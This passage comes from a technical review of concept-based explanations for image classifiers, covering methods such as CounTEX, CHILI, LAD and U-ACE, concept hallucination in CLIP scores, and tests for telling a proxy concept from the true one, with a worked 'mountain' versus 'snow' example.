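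The translation also loses information. On new images, with a ResNet18 as the classifier, the squared error was 25% of the embedding's squared length on the way into CLIP's space and 33% on the way back. For comparison, two images of the same class differ by 68% and 71% on this measure. The translation therefore keeps much of what is specific to an image, but if the classifier relies on a detail that CLIP hardly represents, no phrase can express that detail.

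### What CounTEX improves

CounTEX can use all 1,197 Broden concepts, compared with about 170 in CCE's bank. To compare accuracy, Kim, Oh and colleagues used datasets of animal and bird photographs in which each class has a list of attributes. An explanation of how to turn a "zebra" prediction into "polar bear" should give positive scores to attributes only polar bears have and negative scores to those only zebras have. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random attribute of the new class scores above a random attribute of the old one. CounTEX scored 0.73 to 0.81 and CCE scored 0.58 to 0.71. The largest gap, 0.81 against 0.64, was for a classifier built directly on CLIP, which needs no translation.

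This test measures agreement with what people know about animals, which may differ from what the classifier uses. If a classifier recognised polar bears only by their surroundings, an accurate explanation would give no weight to the colour of their fur and would score lower as a result. CLIP has learned from captions how people describe polar bears, so its directions may score well whatever the classifier relies on.

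CounTEX was also more stable than CCE. Its ranking of concepts stayed almost the same when Kim, Oh and colleagues reworded the prompts, for example by changing "containing" to "having", while CCE's ranking changed a great deal when they drew new example images. But these changes to the prompts were small. A harder test would replace the concept's name with a near-synonym, such as *lawn* for *grass*, or use a version of CLIP trained on different data.

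For the picture of a green apple where CCE identified *grass* as the problem, CounTEX gave its most negative score to *green*, which is clearly better. But CounTEX can still return strange concepts. Its three highest-scoring concepts for changing a prediction from polar bear to grizzly bear were *brown*, *campsite* and *monastery*. *Brown* is right and *campsite* at least suggests a forest, but *monastery* looks like an artifact concept, much like *ashcan* for the skin images.

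### When the score for a part follows the class

Many other methods use the CLIP score directly to measure whether a concept is in an image. A concept bottleneck model, for example, classifies an image from its scores on a list of named concepts. If *tail* has a high score, a reader will assume that the model found a tail.

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2025. They chose a class, a part its members usually have, and a second class without that part (for example, tiger cats, *tail* and gondolas). They compared the CLIP score for the part's name across three sets of images: the first class with the part visible, the first class with the part not visible, and the second class. They did this for ten combinations from ImageNet, ten from CUB (bird photographs) and nine from MonumAI (photographs of monuments). The table gives the mean scores, multiplied by 100.

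| Images | Class with the part | Same class without it | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |
| CUB birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which images without the part scored higher on average than images of the same class with the part. It would be close to 0 if the score detected the part and about 0.5 if the score were unrelated to it.

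On ImageNet, the score drops by only 0.17 when the part is out of sight, but by a further 4.36 for images of the other class. On the bird photographs, it is slightly higher without the part. We can therefore infer from a high score for *tail* that the picture probably shows a cat, but we learn very little about whether it shows a tail. Kazmierczak and colleagues call a high score for an absent concept **concept hallucination**. A likely cause is that CLIP learned from captions of whole images. A close-up of a cat's face is recognisably a cat, and the word "tail" is associated with cats whether or not the tail is in the frame.

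In a concept bottleneck model, the scores for *tail*, *whiskers* and *paw* could all act as proxies for "cat". Researchers often deliberately leave the class's own name out of the concept list, because "it is a cat because it is a cat" explains nothing. The list would then lack the property that the scores actually measure.

The experiment probably overstates the problem somewhat. As Kazmierczak and colleagues point out, images with the part missing include more close-ups, which may raise their scores. An automatic detector labeled which bird images showed the concept, and it may have missed some. One concept was "brown or grayish body", which would be visible in almost any photograph of a whip-poor-will. But MonumAI has its own labels for the architectural features each image shows, and the failure rate there was also 0.40.

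The test did not include CounTEX, and its neutral prompt may not help much. If both prompt vectors have length 1, the product of an image's vector with their difference is proportional to

(score with "a photo of object containing tail") − (score with "a photo of object")

The subtraction corrects for images that match any prompt well, but it does not remove the association between *tail* and cats. Moving an embedding in the *tail* direction may therefore still make it more like a cat's.

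### Separating the object from its context

Kazmierczak and colleagues also propose a remedy, CHILI. The versions of CLIP they studied divide an image into patches and process them in many layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which gather information from selected patches. The CLIP score is the sum of the contributions from each patch through each head in each layer, plus a remainder.

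CHILI first filters out isolated patches with extreme values, which tend to store information about the whole image. It then gives each head a weight between 0 and 1, which is high if the patches that contribute most through that head usually overlap with the concept's true location. CHILI multiplies each head's contribution by its weight and treats the sum as the score for the object. It treats the rest as context, which the concept bottleneck model does not use.

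The method needs no further training of CLIP, but it needs images with the concepts' locations marked, so it brings back some of the labelling that text was supposed to replace. The improvement is also small. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 for telling images with a part from images of the same class without it. The method raised the AUC from 0.495 to 0.596 on ImageNet, from 0.485 to 0.533 on CUB and from 0.550 to 0.587 on MonumAI.

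Classification accuracy also fell only slightly, from 73.55% to 72.80% on ImageNet, from 65.05% to 64.90% on CUB and from 74.67% to 74.34% on MonumAI. This is encouraging, but the AUC is below 0.6, so the new scores still mostly follow the class. The small drop therefore does not show that a model could classify these images well from the parts visible in them.

### Problems with the words themselves

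A phrase can also match the wrong images because of its wording. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in several versions of CLIP. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image embedding as a sum of a few components from a large learned set (here 64 out of 30,000). For each ImageNet class, they measured how much each component usually contributes to the match between the class's images and its name. They then looked for images outside the class that matched the name strongly because one component contributed far more than usual.

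Inspecting the results by hand revealed more than 220 failure cases of four types. They involved words with several meanings (such as "crane", which is a bird or a machine), compound nouns (such as "Egyptian cat"), text within an image, and spurious correlations.

Larger versions of CLIP did better. More detailed prompts also helped, especially with text in images. But the standard template "an image of" helped less with ambiguous words, as one would expect, since it doesn't specify which meaning of a word like "crane" is intended.

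Ambiguity is a risk for a concept bank such as CCE's. *Coach* could mean a bus or a sports trainer, and CLIP might well associate *inside arm* with a person rather than a sofa. Example photographs would show which meaning is intended.

Dreyer and colleagues compared CLIP's text-based classification with linear classifiers trained on image embeddings, which resemble the classifiers behind concept activation vectors. The text-based method was worse with ambiguous words and text in images, but better at resisting spurious correlations. In a skin lesion test, a linear classifier had learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. When the researchers made the images redder, the classifier's accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%.

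The comparison is not entirely even, because Dreyer and colleagues collected the ambiguous cases from CLIP's own mistakes, which puts the text-based method at a disadvantage. Some of the spurious correlations were also already known problems in ImageNet, on which the linear classifiers had trained. Still, the pattern makes sense, because defining a concept with words instead of photographs avoids the accidental features of a particular set of images but introduces the ambiguities of language.

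### Naming neurons with closed and open lists

The choice of vocabulary also matters when researchers name single neurons. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) builds on Network Dissection with a method that can combine concepts, as in "cat and white, or dog". A segmentation model locates the concepts by taking any list of names and assigning each pixel to the name that fits best.

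They tested this open vocabulary on 2,048 neurons of a network that classifies birds by species. For comparison, they used a segmentation model with a closed vocabulary, the categories of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The closed vocabulary worked reasonably well for weak activations, which often matched general things such as water or sky. For strong activations, it offered little beyond *bird* or *animal*. The table gives averages for the strongest activations.

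| Measure | Closed list | Open list |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the named area and the neuron's active area | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Share of the active area that the name covers | 67% | 19% |
| Share of the named area in which the neuron is active | 3% | 13% |

The closed list's names cover most of the active area only because they are broad. For example, *bird* covers the area where a neuron responds to a yellow wing, but the neuron is inactive on almost all of the bird. The open list's names are more specific, but their overlap of 0.077 is still low.

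The comparison also favours the open list because La Rosa and Gilpin had refined it for this task, with species, colours, shapes and parts of birds. A closed list of bird terms might have done nearly as well, so the result is better evidence for choosing suitable words than for leaving the list open.

The 100 people surveyed rated the closed list's names higher for whether the concepts appeared in the pictures (3.83 out of 5 against 3.32), but much lower for relevance to the task (2.59 against 4.30). A non-expert has little reason to reject the name *bird* for a picture of a bird, so asking people whether a name fits can favour names that don't explain anything.

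La Rosa and Gilpin also ran the bird network on the labelled photographs in ADE20k. Some neurons then received names such as *pool table* and *car*, with overlaps of up to 0.328. These overlaps are much higher than the open list's average on bird photographs, but the names are meaningless for a network that classifies birds.

### Neurons that respond to something missing

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows how even a complete vocabulary can produce the wrong name for a neuron that responds to an absence. Suppose a neuron helps to recognise Irish setters partly by ruling out spaniels. It adds the signal from a red-fur detector and subtracts the signal from a spaniel-snout detector. With invented numbers, a dog with a red-fur signal of 3 and no spaniel snout gives 3 − 0 = 3. If the same dog had a spaniel's snout with a signal of 2, the result would be 3 − 2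 = 1.

Most methods name a neuron from the images or regions that activate it most strongly. For this neuron, those images show red fur and no spaniel snouts, so a method would probably name it *red fur*. Adding *spaniel snout* to the list of candidate names would not help, because none of those images show one. Hesse and colleagues did not test text-based naming, so this misnaming is an inference from how the methods work.

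They tested whether such neurons are common in networks trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In a ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch, 0.16 with a random patch and 0.03 with a patch of the kind that activates the neuron least. Activation fell similarly in VGG19, an older network, from 2.98 to 0.94, and fell less in a vision transformer, a newer type. Many neurons that responded to one breed of dog were suppressed by features of similar breeds.

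Explanations that can include "not", such as those of La Rosa and Gilpin, do not necessarily solve the problem. Hesse and colleagues pasted in concepts that an earlier method of this type had marked with "not", and the neuron's activation fell no further than with random patches. In that method, "not spaniel" means only that the neuron's active area does not overlap with spaniels, and it also does not overlap with most things that have no effect on the neuron.

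Correcting for a feature's presence but not its absence can leave a classifier's fault in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-lesion classifier on images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. They then used a standard correction to stop the classifier from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. The classifier still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of cancer, and correctly classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch. Correcting for the absence as well raised its accuracy on those lesions to 43%.

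### Tying names to image regions

Two proposals from 2026 try to make the names more dependable. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) links each name to places in the image. For each class, a language model suggests 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. The method, LAD, draws a small red circle at each point of a grid on the image and computes the CLIP score between each marked image and each phrase. The scores form a map of where each phrase fits best.

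LAD then looks for directions in the classifier's embedding space that reproduce the classifier's activations when combined according to these maps:

A ≈ S Wᵀ

Each row of A holds the activations at one place in one image, and the matching row of S holds each phrase's CLIP score at that place. The method keeps S fixed and learns only W, which contains one direction for each phrase. Earlier methods learned both S and W, so a person had to name the directions afterwards.

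Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes by adding or removing the most important concepts and measuring the effect on the prediction. Higher scores are better. LAD scored 0.973 for adding concepts and 0.902 for removing them, while FACE, the strongest of the earlier methods that don't name their concepts, scored 0.952 and 0.939. When they learned S instead of taking it from CLIP, LAD's removal score fell to 0.507. On photographs of the retina, LAD had the best removal score, 0.954 against 0.863 for FACE.

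These results show that the directions matter to the classifier, but they do not test whether the names are accurate. If someone swapped "pointy ears" and "whiskers" in the list after training, every score would stay the same, because the calculations use the maps, not the words. The accuracy of the names depends on CLIP's maps. If CLIP's map for "pointy ears" covers the cat's whole head, the direction will represent the whole head too. A better check would compare each map with the regions people have marked as that part.

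Another limit is that LAD can report only phrases the language model suggests. These phrases suit the class, and some describe the background, such as "crowd in the background", but the model is unlikely to suggest a hospital tag for a bone X-ray.

### Showing a cluster of concepts

In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) accept that CLIP mixes up related concepts. In a collection of pictures of cats, dogs and cars, for example, the scores for *hair*, *muzzle* and *tail* rise and fall together. Their model combines such concepts into a few nodes and displays each node as a word cloud. A person might read a cloud with these three words as "furry animal".

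Each node computes a weighted sum of the concept scores and of the smaller and larger score in each pair. For two concepts with scores u₁ and u₂, the formula is

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b min(u₁, u₂) + c max(u₁, u₂)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The b term is large only if both concepts score highly, while the c term is large if either does. The first concept's share in the node is a₁ + (b + c)/2, which determines its importance in the word cloud. The model learns which concepts to group while it learns to classify, without being given the groups.

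With eight nodes, CHOQOLATE was the most accurate of the compared methods on two of four datasets and came second on the other two. On CUB, which has 200 bird species, it reached only 34.2%, against 35.8% for the best competitor, which was also limited to eight values. Eight nodes are probably too few for such similar classes.

A word cloud is less likely to mislead than the single word *tail*, because it does not imply that the model found a tail. It is also less precise. A developer who sees *hair*, *muzzle* and *tail* cannot tell which of them matters, or whether the model responds to something else that occurs with all three.

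### What a larger vocabulary can and cannot fix

A larger vocabulary helps most when the missing concept has an ordinary name and someone thinks of it. La Rosa and Gilpin found a neuron in a scene classifier that seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. ADE20k has no label for either, so the method chose *trade name* and *brand*, which are good hints. After they added the missing concepts to the list, the method included them in the explanation and the overlap improved.

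But someone had to look at the neuron's images and notice that a name was missing. Until then, the segmentation model could only label each pixel of a shop with one of the names it had.

Some things that a network represents have no obvious name. Dreyer and colleagues compared CLIP's components with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a list of thousands of categories, and found that a large share of the components matched none of the names well. Some of these components represented things that are easy to name but absent from the list, such as clip art or video-game graphics. La Rosa and Gilpin also found neurons whose most strongly activating images shared a visual pattern that no concept on their list described.

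Longer lists also contain more near-synonyms. In La Rosa and Gilpin's results, one neuron was labeled *CD player* based on human labels and *video player* based on the segmentation model. Either label is a reasonable hint, but a search that keeps only a few concepts may pick one over the other because of a small difference in their vectors.

A very long list of concepts can also fit almost anything, just as a large enough set of random concepts can. CounTEX's list has more than twice as many concepts as the smaller versions of CLIP have embedding dimensions (512). The penalty on the weights usually prevents an explanation from combining very many concepts, but with a list this long, a close fit is weaker evidence that the names are right.

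## How can a practitioner tell a proxy from the true concept?

Seven tests can help a practitioner decide whether a suggested concept is the true one or a proxy. They range from a check that takes a few minutes to one that requires new or edited photographs. A proxy that overlaps strongly with the true concept can pass several of these tests, so passing one does not confirm that the suggested concept is the true one.

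### Look for the concept in the pictures

In CCE, a concept with a negative score should be visible in the photograph. If it isn't, as when *grass* gets a negative score for a picture of a green apple, the name is wrong for that picture. A concept with a positive score should be absent from the photograph, so the practitioner can check the training images of the correct class instead. If *mountain* gets a positive score for a picture of a dog but hardly any training photographs of dogs show mountains, the model is unlikely to have learned to rely on them.

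Some methods also show where in an image a concept's vector responds. One is Visual-TCAV, a newer version of the sensitivity method. If its map for *mountain* highlights the ground around a dog's feet instead of the skyline, the vector probably responds to snow. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses Visual-TCAV to study generated example images.

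This test can mislead because a classifier may not use something that is plainly visible. A high CLIP score for a part is even weaker evidence, since the score mostly reflects the class.

*ConceptSMILE* (July 2026) quantifies this check. It divides a photograph into about seven regions, blacks out different combinations of them, and records how much each concept's score changes. The score for *optic disc*, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, should change most when the method blacks out the region containing the disc. The paper tests this on 40 photographs of retinas with MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture.

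The vision-language model's scores for blood vessels correlated with the masking in all four image collections, with coefficients from 0.58 to 0.71. But across both systems and all three concepts, only 7 of the 24 correlations were statistically significant under one of the two weighting schemes. Each collection supplied only ten photographs, so the study may have missed some real relationships. Pasting a hospital logo into the picture also changed much of MedSAM's explanation for vessels. Its overlap with the original explanation was between 0.25 and 0.43, where 1 would mean no change.

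The study did not include a diagnostic classifier, so it can show that the score for *lesion* depends on visible lesions, but not that any diagnosis depends on them.

### Relearn the vectors from other images

A practitioner can retrain each concept vector on different example images and rerun the search. If *mountain* falls from first place to fortieth, its original rank depended on details of the first set of examples. The practitioner can also test one suspected detail by changing it, for instance by using only images of mountains without snow.

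Using generated pictures as new examples can make a vector look more reliable than it is. Astolfi and colleagues produced 200 pictures of each of 41 concepts with each of three image generators. They trained vectors for the same concept on separate subsets of the pictures and compared them. At every subset size, vectors from generated pictures were more similar to each other than vectors from real photographs were. But the average cosine between a vector from generated pictures and the one from real photographs was only 0.54 to 0.59, depending on the generator, and for *cast iron* it was 0.16 to 0.31. The generated pictures were probably too alike, so their vectors were consistent but didn't capture the variety of the real thing.

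The stability of a concept's rank across collections therefore cannot reliably distinguish a proxy from the true concept. *Mountain* may keep its rank because every collection shows snowy mountains, or because the network represents mountains and snow in similar ways. Even *snow*, the true concept, could rank lower with a different collection, since vectors for the same concept from ADE20k and Pascal were almost perpendicular on average.

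### Compare with a model that lacks the dependence

A practitioner can run the same concept search on a control model without the suspected correlation, as the CCE paper did for a correlation it had planted. A concept that ranks equally high for both models probably reflects the class or the photographs, not a fault in the suspect model. For example, *muzzle* might rank high for dogs in both models.

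However, an ordinary control model can't separate *mountain* from *snow*. A model trained on photographs of dogs in mixed surroundings relies on neither, so both should rank low. The practitioner needs a comparison in which the two differ, such as a model trained on the same photographs minus those with mountains. If *mountain* still ranks first for that model, its last layer cannot have learned the dependence from mountains in the training photographs. The model still relies on snow, and the *mountain* vector still overlaps with the snow direction.

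Several models that depend on a concept to different degrees give stronger evidence than two. In *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) trained three small networks to tell cars from planes in pictures that each had a letter, U or Z, pasted into the corner. All the cars had a U in the first training set, half did in the second, and none did in the third. The importance of the U for the class "car" should fall from the first model to the third, and it did for their own method and for others they tried. However, their concept bank included the letter. If it had been missing, a proxy for it might have followed the same pattern.

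Retraining may also change the model more than intended, especially if many images are removed from the training data. Finding no difference is not reassuring either, because Adebayo and colleagues found no significant difference in the scores of the other concepts between a normal model and models that relied on a hidden signal.

### Add irrelevant concepts

Some concept will rank first even if every vector in the bank is meaningless. A practitioner can check how high a concept can rank by chance by adding concepts that should be irrelevant to the task. If *mountain* ranks no higher than the best of 50 such concepts, its rank is not evidence that it matters.

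Piratla and colleagues show mathematically why long concept lists make an ordinary regression less reliable. In their model, the one relevant concept has a score of 1, and each irrelevant concept has a score that varies randomly around 0 because its vector is noisy. Suppose, for illustration, that these random scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The probability that the relevant concept outscores a single irrelevant one is then about 97.7%. The probability that it outscores all the irrelevant concepts falls to about 79% when there are 10 of them and about 32% when there are 50.

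Their method, U-ACE (Uncertainty-Aware Concept Explanations), reduces the problem by estimating how reliable each concept's score is. CLIP first scores each image against the concept's name, which gives cos θ, the cosine between the image and text vectors. U-ACE then measures how well a linear readout of the classifier's own embeddings can reproduce those CLIP scores across the probe images. It expresses the quality of the match as cos α, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The concept's score m and its margin of error s are

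m = cos θ × cos α

s = sin θ × sin α

If cos θ is 0.3 and the match is good (cos α = 0.9), the score is 0.27 and the margin of error is 0.42. With a poor match (cos α = 0.2), the score drops to 0.06 and the margin rises to 0.93. U-ACE then fits a regression that predicts the classifier's raw class score from the concept scores, penalizing the weights of uncertain concepts more strongly. It ranks the concepts by their weight divided by the weight's standard deviation.

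For the car and plane networks, Piratla and colleagues began with 12 relevant concepts: seven for cars, three for planes and the two letters. They added up to 50 animal concepts and tracked the average rank of the original 12. The average is 6.5 with no animals added, and a random ordering of all 62 concepts would give 31.5. They present the results only as a graph, in which U-ACE keeps the original concepts near the top even with 50 animals. Two other regressions on CLIP-based scores, which ignore uncertainty, get steadily worse as animals are added.

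U-ACE also did better in a larger test. Piratla and colleagues took 40 ImageNet classes for which annotators had identified an incidental feature, such as a door for the class "doormat", and searched a bank of 2,020 words. The known feature was among the top ten concepts for 25 classes with U-ACE, and for 14 and 22 with the other two methods. It was among the top 50 for 36, 31 and 29 classes, respectively. Even with the right word in the bank, someone reading only U-ACE's top ten would have missed it for 15 of the 40 classes. Piratla and colleagues did not systematically count how many of the other highly ranked words were wrong.

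U-ACE's rankings also changed less than those of other methods when the probe images for a scene classifier were switched from ADE20k to Pascal. Important concepts still moved by an average of 19% of the list's length, or roughly 140 places on a list of about 730 concepts, compared with 32% to 41% for the other methods.

A good proxy can pass this test because it is not noise. Suppose the *mountain* vector has a cosine of 0.6 to the snow direction and the examples determine that vector precisely. U-ACE would probably reduce its score only slightly, and *mountain* would rank above every animal. The practitioner should therefore also add other plausible concepts, such as *snow*, *whiteness* and *pine tree*. If one of these receives most of the score instead, *mountain* was probably a proxy.

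Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, use a related statistical test to compare a whole embedding space with noise. They assume that meaningful concepts make some directions special, while pure noise looks the same from every direction. They rotate each image's embedding at random, which keeps its length but destroys any preferred directions, and check whether the real embeddings show more directional structure than the rotated ones. CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs clearly did, but its embeddings of random-pixel images did not (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 on the two measures). This is good evidence that CLIP has structure worth interpreting, but it does not show that the vector for *mountain* lies along any of that structure, or that the name fits. Zhao and colleagues also note that the test does not deal with structured noise.

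### Measure what the concepts leave unexplained

If the bank lacks the true concept, the concepts it does contain may be unable to reproduce the classifier's decision. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues introduced Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which makes this gap visible. It takes the weight vector w that the last layer uses for a class and writes it as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a residual r:

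w = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ + r

If *mountain* were the only concept and had a cosine of 0.6 to w, the residual would contain 64% of the squared length of w. A large residual suggests that the bank lacks something. Repeating the calculation with the concepts replaced by the same number of random vectors helps show whether a residual is large.

In 2020, Yeh and colleagues proposed a completeness score based on accuracy. A small trained network converts the concept scores back into an embedding, and the rest of the original model classifies it. Completeness is

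(accuracy from concepts − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

If the original model is right 90% of the time, guessing gives 20% and the concepts give 76%, completeness is 0.56/0.70 = 0.8.

#### Why a small residual does not prove the names right

Piratla and colleagues analyse a bank that contains only two concepts, both almost irrelevant. Suppose the output depends only on a direction u, while both concepts point almost entirely along a perpendicular direction v. With invented numbers:

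c₁ = 0.05u + 0.95v

c₂ = 0.03u + 0.97v

The cosines between these concepts and u are only about 0.05 and 0.03. But 48.5c₁ − 47.5c₂ equals u exactly, so an ordinary regression fits the output with no residual. U-ACE would give both concepts scores near zero. Large weights with opposite signs on similar concepts are therefore a warning, even if the fit is excellent.

A flexible reconstruction can also hide bad concepts. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* tested the procedure behind the completeness score on two explanations of an image classifier. The first used the classifier's own weight vectors, so it was accurate by construction. The second used random vectors with random importances. The reconstruction matched the classifier's top answer for 97.6% of images with the random explanation, but only 9.0% with the accurate one. With a different training objective,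 both figures were about 6%. The reconstruction is a small network with about a million adjustable parameters, so it can probably learn to recover the classifier's answer even from random vectors.

The paper proposes a stricter measure, SURF, which multiplies each concept's score by its stated importance and adds up the results. It has no parameters to train, and it compares the outputs for all classes instead of only the top one. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 the worst, the accurate explanation had an error of 0. Randomizing only the importances raised it to 0.86, and randomizing the vectors as well raised it to 0.88. Seven published methods that discover their own concepts had errors between 0.195 and 0.932 on the same classifier.

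SURF is a better way to check whether a list of concepts and importances leads to the model's output, although it covers only the last layer. It still does not test whether the concepts' names are correct. The explanation with a perfect score consists of the classifier's weight vectors, which have no names except those of the classes.

A residual can also be small because the missing concept is rare. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of reconstructing embeddings from a fixed vocabulary. If no combination of the listed vectors comes closer to the true concepts than a distance δ, the error is at least σδ, where σ is small when one of the true concepts hardly varies across the images. A concept that causes only a few mistakes may barely raise the average residual, so the practitioner should measure the residual on those mistakes separately. If the listed vectors span the whole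 embedding space, δ is zero and the bound is zero too.

### Change the concept in the image

The most direct test is to change the concept in the picture and rerun the whole classifier. If the prediction does not change with the concept, the score was misleading. Kim, Oh and colleagues, who developed CounTEX, tested a photograph of a hippopotamus that a classifier had mistaken for a rhinoceros. When they changed the background to water, the classifier correctly identified the hippopotamus.

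This is stronger evidence than a score because it doesn't depend on a concept vector. But a new background changes several concepts. It adds water and may also remove dry ground or grass, make the picture bluer, hide the animal's feet and leave unnatural edges around its body. Any of these could have changed the prediction, and a few more edits would help to separate them. If a plain blue background also corrects the mistake, water may be a proxy for colour. If almost any new background works, the problem was probably something in the old one. Another useful test would be to put a rhinoceros in water and see whether the classifier labels it a hippopotamus.

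Image-editing models make such tests easier. Astolfi and colleagues asked GPT-Image-1 to remove a named concept from photographs while changing as little else as possible. They tested four classifiers on 41 concepts, each paired with a class, such as *grass* with golf balls. Larger drops in a concept's importance after its removal tended to accompany larger drops in the probability of the class, with a rank correlation of 0.66. This suggests that the importance scores reflect how the classifiers actually behave, although most of the changes in importance were close to zero.

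The correlation may come partly from the method, because Visual-TCAV calculates importance from the gradients of the class score. An edit that damages the whole picture could also lower both quantities. This is likely for some of the requested edits, since removing *sphere* from a golf ball or *striped* from a zebra takes away much of the object. A practitioner should look at every edited picture and, for comparison, have the editing model remove something irrelevant of about the same size.

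*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* objects to older removal tests, such as painting over pixels, because nobody knows how to delete one concept completely without affecting others, and because the altered input may be unlike anything the model has seen. A grey rectangle over a mountain might change the model's answer because the rectangle is unfamiliar rather than because the mountain is gone. Comparing photographs that naturally differ in the concept avoids this problem, though the photographs may differ in other ways too.

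### Erase the concept inside the network

Erasing a concept from an embedding takes less work than editing a photograph. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses erasure to look for two kinds of minimal concept sets, meaning sets from which no concept can be left out. A set of the first kind is sufficient for the prediction, which stays the same when the method erases every other concept on the list. Erasing a set of the second kind changes the prediction.

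One of their erasure methods replaces an embedding z with

z − CG⁺(Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the concept vectors, G is CᵀC, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse even if some concepts are redundant. The list t contains the desired score of each concept, which is 0 for those to erase and the old score for the rest. The formula makes the smallest change that produces these scores.

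This exposes a proxy only if the true concept is on the list. Suppose again that *mountain* has a cosine of 0.6 to the snow direction. If *snow* is not on the list, erasing *mountain* also removes 0.6² = 36% of the embedding's snow component, which may change the prediction and make *mountain* look like a real cause. If *snow* is on the list, the method keeps the *snow* score fixed while erasing *mountain*, and the effect disappears.

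A single picture can also have many minimal sets. For car pictures that a ResNet18 classified correctly, one combination of their algorithms found an average of 548 sufficient sets per picture and 1,602 sets whose removal changed the answer. Some sets recur, and in most of the image groups they studied, ten or fewer sets covered every image.

For satellite images of crops that CLIP classified correctly, the five most widely applicable explanations included the concepts *fairy* and *coal*. A common one for ships combined *boat*, *sausage*, *wreck* and *sea*. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts like these as signs of spurious reasoning. They could also be proxies, since the general vocabulary of 150 concepts may have lacked a good term for the texture of a field.

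To measure how often this happened, they had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge whether each concept was relevant to the class. This tests whether a concept is plausible, not whether the classifier uses it. For the model that learned to recognise dogs by snow, a sensible judge would call *muzzle* relevant and *snow* irrelevant, so the explanation that correctly named *snow* would get the lower mark.

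### A worked example: "mountain" for a dog

Suppose a classifier misclassifies an image of a dog on a lawn as a cat, and CCE ranks *mountain* first with a positive score. The concept bank does not include *snow*, and the developer does not know that this matters. The numbers below are invented.

1. The developer looks through 100 training photographs of dogs. Mountains appear in 30 of them, pine trees in 25 and snow in all 100. *Snow* and *pine tree* go on a list of rivals. In a less extreme case, with snow in a fifth of the photographs, the developer might notice it only after comparing them with pictures of cats.

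2. Of the 100 example images that define *mountain*, 60 show snow. The developer trains a new vector from mountains without snow and reruns the search on 50 misclassified dogs. The average rank of *mountain* drops from 2 to 15, so much of its score probably came from the snow in the examples. Had the rank stayed the same, the network might still represent mountains and snow in similar ways, and the next steps would still be necessary.

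3. The developer adds *snow*, *pine tree* and 20 unrelated concepts to the bank. *Snow* now ranks first for 46 of the 50 photographs, and *mountain* usually receives no weight. The residual of the weight vector for "dog" also shrinks. If *mountain* had ranked no higher than the unrelated concepts, the developer could have discarded it here.

4. The developer retrains the last layer without the 30 photographs that show mountains. With the original bank, *mountain* still ranks near the top, although this model has learned nothing from dogs near mountains.

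5. Finally, the developer collects four sets of 50 new photographs of dogs, as similar as possible except for snow and mountains, and runs the original classifier on them.

| Surroundings | Dogs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No snow, no mountain | 14% |
| Mountain only | 18% |
| Snow only | 74% |
| Snow and mountain | 76% |

Snow raises accuracy by about 60 percentage points whether or not there is a mountain. Mountains raise it by 2 to 4 points, which could easily be chance with 50 photographs per set. The decision depends mainly on this comparison, but the earlier steps help when neither concept has an effect.

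| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Mountains help and snow does not | Keep *mountain* |
| Snow helps and mountains do not | Replace *mountain* with *snow* |
| Both help | Keep *mountain* and add *snow* |
| Neither helps, and *mountain* ranks just as high on a control model | Discard *mountain* |
| Neither helps, but *mountain* ranks high only on the suspect model | Treat *mountain* as a possible hint and look for another concept |

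Here the developer renames the concept from *mountain* to *snow* and collects photographs of dogs on grass, sand and pavement. If the developer had trusted the original name, they might have collected photographs of dogs on snowy plains, which would not have fixed the fault.

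## What can be done when the bank lacks the true concept?

In the worked example, the developer found *snow* by looking through photographs of dogs, and adding it to the bank fixed the explanation. Other missing concepts may be much harder to spot and may not have names. Researchers can respond in four ways, which differ in how much the reader learns from them. The table shows the likely result of each response for a model that relies on snow when the bank contains *mountain* but not *snow*.

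| Response | What carries the information about snow | What the reader sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the bank | A new concept vector | *Snow*, or a group of snowy pictures without a name | Someone has to think of the concept or name it |
| Correct for missing concepts | Unnamed variables computed from the embedding | *Mountain*, with an adjusted effect | The reader does not learn that snow matters |
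| Add an unnamed part to the model | Extra inputs to the final layer | *Mountain* and an unexplained remainder | Much of the decision may have no explanation |
| Let named concepts carry it | The score for *mountain* itself | *Mountain*, with no sign of a gap | The score no longer matches its name |

### Extending the bank

Domain experts are an obvious source of more concepts. Daneshjou and colleagues got their 48 clinical terms from dermatologists, and Abid and colleagues added *lateral view* because they already knew how their X-rays differed. But experts mostly list what they would look for themselves, and a classifier may rely on something they would ignore, such as a hospital tag.

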